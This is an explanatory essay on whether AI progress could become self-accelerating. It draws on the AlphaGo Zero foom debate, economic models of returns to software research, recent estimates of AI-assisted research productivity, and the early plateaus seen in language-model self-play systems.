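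### The 2017 dispute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had long disagreed about "foom", a nickname for a sudden rise in which one AI system overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought that a powerful AI would need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialized parts from different companies, so no single project would pull far ahead.

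Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate. The program was trained without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries, and it still played better than its predecessors. One laboratory built it from a simple design. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind hardly bothered with human opponents. Much of Yudkowsky's earlier argument had been about systems that improve themselves, but he concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM".

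He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, and that AlphaGo Zero is not a general AI. He expected skeptics to argue instead that the real world contains facts that even a very fast AI would be slow to learn. He asked them to write that assumption down so that later evidence could count against it.

The assumption is more plausible than Yudkowsky allowed, because AlphaGo Zero took few days to learn but many games. A commenter on his essay estimated that a serious player plays about 44,000 games in a lifetime. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its three-day run, over 100 times as many. Other commenters objected that people also learn from set problems and from discussing games, so the number of games isn't a fair comparison. The program could get so much practice because a computer can simulate Go exactly and quickly. An AI that had to wait for a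 medical trial to learn each result would lose most of that advantage.

Hanson replied that the dispute had been about how fast one system could improve relative to the rest of the world, across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he thought AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most useful software combines many such tools, and the hard part is managing the combination, so a program that does one task with one main tool is poor evidence about a system that has to do every task.

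To some extent, the two were answering different questions. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can improve very quickly in one domain without human knowledge of that domain, but not that a single system can do this in many domains at once. Even AlphaZero, which learned three games by the same method, needed a separately trained network for each.

Language models provide better evidence on breadth. In later comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, because a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialized programs. That supports Yudkowsky's view of how far a simple design can go. But Kokotajlo also estimated that GPT-3 had been only a year or two ahead of everyone else, which falls well short of one project overtaking the world.

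Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people want, drew a different lesson. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, described the training loop as one case of a general recipe:

1. Start with a policy that makes quick but weak decisions.
2. Use it many times over to reach a better decision, which he calls amplification.
3. Train the policy to make the better decision directly, then repeat.

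In Go, the tree search amplifies the policy. In other fields, the policy might be a question-answering system that splits a hard question into easier ones and answers each separately.

Christiano hoped to find a kind of amplification that makes a system more capable without changing its aims for the worse. His account also suggests that such a loop would move towards a fixed point, where amplification no longer changes the policy's decisions. AlphaGo Zero had not reached one, since search still added over 2,000 Elo points to the finished network.

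In the discussion of Christiano's post, a participant pointed out that the training loop is unusually well grounded in Go because every simulated game has a winner, even if both players move at random. Training uses these results to correct the network's estimates. A system that splits questions into smaller questions has no comparable result to learn from.

### Diminishing returns and the human range

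In January 2018, Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy published a post that used chess to argue against an "intelligence explosion." The mathematician I. J. Good had claimed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The post points out that chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved at a similar rate. If designing machines is like playing chess, a machine whose intelligence grew exponentially would get better at designing others only at a steady rate.

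The post expresses this as an equation in which intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. With base-10 logarithms, a machine with an intelligence of 10 might gain one unit a year, while one with an intelligence of 1,000 would gain three. A hundredfold increase in intelligence only triples the pace, so growth is barely faster than linear. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself, the pace would rise a hundredfold and growth would be exponential.

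The post's author found it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but didn't claim to know. Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale used. Every 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so steady gains in Elo mean exponential growth in the odds. In Jones's Hex experiments, ten times the computing added 500 Elo points, which multiplies the odds by about 18. The returns to computing therefore diminish in Elo but increase in odds. Neither scale measures how much a better machine would help design the next one.

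Diminishing returns are also compatible with a fast passage through the human range. Suppose that the world champion is 1,000 points above a good amateur, and that a program on fixed hardware gains 500 points every time its total training time grows tenfold. (The numbers are invented, apart from the Hex slope.)

| Training time | Level |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | good amateur |
| 100 hours (about four days) | world champion |
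| 10,000 hours (about 14 months) | 1,000 points above the champion |

Improvement was extremely fast in the first four days and close to flat over the following year, so looking at either period alone would be misleading.

AlphaGo Zero's early progress was similar: it went from playing like a beginner to overtaking AlphaGo Lee in only 33 hours. CITP can therefore be right about the returns while Yudkowsky is right about the speed. How long a program stays near human level depends on how wide the human range is, how much each tenfold increase in computing improves the program, and how quickly the computing accumulates. We can't infer the width of the human range in AI research from its width in Go.

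### When progress that feeds on itself speeds up

Economists have a more direct test, which compares the growth of research output with the growth of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets it out with a standard model of innovation. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same hardware do twice as much work, and let E be research effort. The model is

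growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

Here β measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better, λ measures how much extra effort helps, and θ is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β is the return to research effort, roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles.

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed amount of hardware. When A doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much research, so E doubles too. Replacing E with A in the formula makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). As the software improves, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but when r is above 1, the extra research effort more than makes up for the added difficulty.

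In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine AI researchers who each write one paper a month. After a certain number of papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run twice as many researchers. In a "fizzle", each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while in an explosion it takes only 1.5 times as many.

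| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed (fizzle) | Months | Papers needed (explosion) | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

By this definition, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. In the explosion, the doublings shorten so quickly that the model predicts infinite progress after eight months, so the model must stop being realistic before then.

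Epoch AI's best data come from Stockfish, whose developers estimate how many Elo points each update adds. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have added as many points. It measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. For four other kinds of software, it had only an average rate of progress and measured effort by the number of people publishing research.

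| Software | Central estimate of r | Time for each doubling compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 0.83 | 15% longer |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

None of these estimates clearly differs from 1. The Stockfish estimate has a standard error of 0.15, and the computer vision range is 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI gives the most weight to the Stockfish estimate and calls it weak evidence against an explosion, provided that AI research resembles work on chess programs. The other estimates point towards an explosion, but some measure the wrong quantity for this model. The computer vision data, for example, measure the computing needed to train a system, but the model uses the computing needed to run one.

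Hardware also improved rapidly throughout these periods. Some of the software ideas may have worked only because researchers had faster machines to try them on. If so, the estimates overstate how much progress is possible on fixed hardware.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* adjusts the evidence to account for shortages of computing power and for AI systems becoming smarter. Its median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it gives a probability of about 60% that progress would accelerate, at least initially. The evidence is therefore compatible with very different outcomes, from each doubling taking almost three times as long as the last to each taking about 40% less time.

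The learning curves from Go and Hex can't establish the value of r, because they show how much strength a fixed method gains from more training, while r depends on how much the method itself improves with more research. The Stockfish estimate is closer to what we need, but it describes people improving a chess program rather than an AI improving itself.

### AI research today

Epoch AI's model assumes that AI systems do all the research, whereas at present they do only part of it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add the link between a model's abilities and the amount of research that gets done. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

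- The return to research, r. They set it at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
- The proportional increase in research effort for each additional index point. This is the least certain of the three.
- The gain in index points from more efficient algorithms. They estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

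If the other two values are 1 and 6.5, the increase in research effort must exceed about 0.15, meaning each point on the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI helped engineers work faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Productivity therefore rose about 9% per point, which makes the product of the three numbers about 0.6.

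Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The engineers judged their own productivity, and the survey appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over the same 16 points would be a gain of only about 4% per point. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those points to reach the threshold.

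They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. An average since early 2025 could also understate the current figure. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In the METR note, the two researchers call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

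A burst of progress could also run out. If two steps each take half the computing in a process and AI can improve only one, eliminating that step's computing would only double the overall efficiency. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to claims that agents are only taking the low-hanging fruit by comparing an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Further progress may require more training data or more computing for experiments.

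Fast progress alone is poor evidence of a self-amplifying loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress becomes harder. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research can speed up progress without changing the number. The number can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. The rapid improvement from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero is best explained by productive researchers with a lot of computing power, since none of the programs did any of the research.

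### Self-play in language models

Few tasks for language models can be scored as reliably as a game of Go, where the rules determine the winner. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that tasks in ordinary language often lack a well-defined environment or a dependable automatic check.

Researchers usually adapt self-play to language models by having a model both write tasks and solve them. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three roles: a proposer, a solver, and a verifier that provides the training signal. In Go, the opponent's moves set the solver's problems, and the rules act as the verifier.

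*Absolute Zero* (2025) keeps a verifier of this kind by using computer code. The model writes a short program and an input for it. A computer runs the program to find the output, and checks that the code is safe and always gives the same result. The solver then has to do one of three things:

- predict the output from the program and the input;
- find an input that produces a given output;
- write a program that fits a set of examples.

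The model can make up its own tasks without also having to decide which answers are right.

R-Zero, another system from 2025, has no such outside check. One copy of the model writes questions, and another answers each one several times. The most common answer counts as correct. According to *Questioning the Questions* (2026), R-Zero keeps the questions on which 30% to 80% of the answers agree. This filter is meant to remove questions that are too easy or too hard.

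R-Zero improves at first and then gets worse. To find out why, *Questioning the Questions* took 200 questions from each of five rounds and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judge whether they made sense. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made the problem worse, probably because a question with no correct answer produces scattered answers, as a difficult question does, so it can pass for one of suitable difficulty.

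The same study then trained a model with about 4 billion weights separately on the original questions and on a repaired set. Progress was similar early on, but the model's final average on seven mathematics tests was 49.91 with the repaired questions and 46.54 with the originals. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline. This problem is more basic than KataGo's misjudgment of rings, because KataGo's training games had correct final results, whereas R-Zero can learn from wrong answers or from questions that have no answer.

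*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tracked how much new, learnable information each round offered the model. This measure reached zero in round 3, before the model's accuracy peaked, and then fluctuated around zero while the loop kept producing questions and updating the weights.

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a cause that resembles the rock-paper-scissors cycle. Systems like R-Zero discourage repeated questions only within the current batch, so the question writer can return to the same types of question in later rounds. They also compare questions by wording, so two questions can count as different even if they require the same reasoning. An opponent pool reuses past versions, whereas these systems need to remember past questions well enough to avoid repeating them.

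Other studies also found that most of the gains came early. *Dr. Zero* (2026) describes models that learn to search for information by setting themselves questions. They improved substantially in the first round. In the second, the results depended on model size, and further rounds added little or nothing.

In *EvoCoT* (2025), the model receives the questions and answers and generates only the reasoning between them, so this isn't quite self-play. The gains levelled off in much the same way. One model's score rose from 51.2 to 53.5 points, then slipped to 52.9. A weaker model improved slightly in the first round, then declined in the next two. The paper suggests that the weaker model may not have been able to write reasoning good enough to learn from.

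A plateau can also come from a shortage of tasks. *RemoteZero* (2026) reports on a system that answers questions about satellite images. Its improvement was levelling off by the sixth round with a fixed set of training questions, but it kept improving when the researchers doubled the accumulated questions for each new version. This is hopeful, but doubling the data every time soon becomes expensive, as does multiplying the computing for each new Go program.

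Liu, Qi and colleagues explain the early plateaus in general terms. The loop produces more data, but the data contain no more for the next version to learn. They propose three remedies, and AlphaGo Zero had a counterpart to the first two:

- Let the roles strengthen one another, so that a model which is stronger in one role can improve the others. In AlphaGo Zero, the search was stronger than the network and taught it.
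- Give the model more weights and more computing as there is more to learn. DeepMind doubled the network's depth for the longer run, although it didn't enlarge the network during training.
- Bring in new tasks and information from outside. AlphaGo Zero had less need of this, because the rules of Go can generate an enormous number of new positions.

Some successors to R-Zero use outside material. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, which shows the question writer a few human examples and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. SPICE bases its questions on a large collection of documents. KataGo's developers similarly started some training games from positions that self-play would rarely reach.

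Most of these experiments are small. Several used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so they don't show what a leading AI company could achieve with far more computing power. Their rounds also aren't equivalent to AlphaGo Zero's batches of 25,000 games, because a single round can include a lot of training. As with AlphaGo Zero, people designed the learning method.

Some tasks in AI research resemble Go in that a computer can score each attempt. For example, it can time a piece of code and check its output, so an AI system can try thousands of versions and keep the fastest. But finding out whether a new network design still works at a much larger size may take an expensive training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check. They also think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term for narrow abilities, such as programming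 and mathematics, than for the broad abilities that most of the economy depends on.
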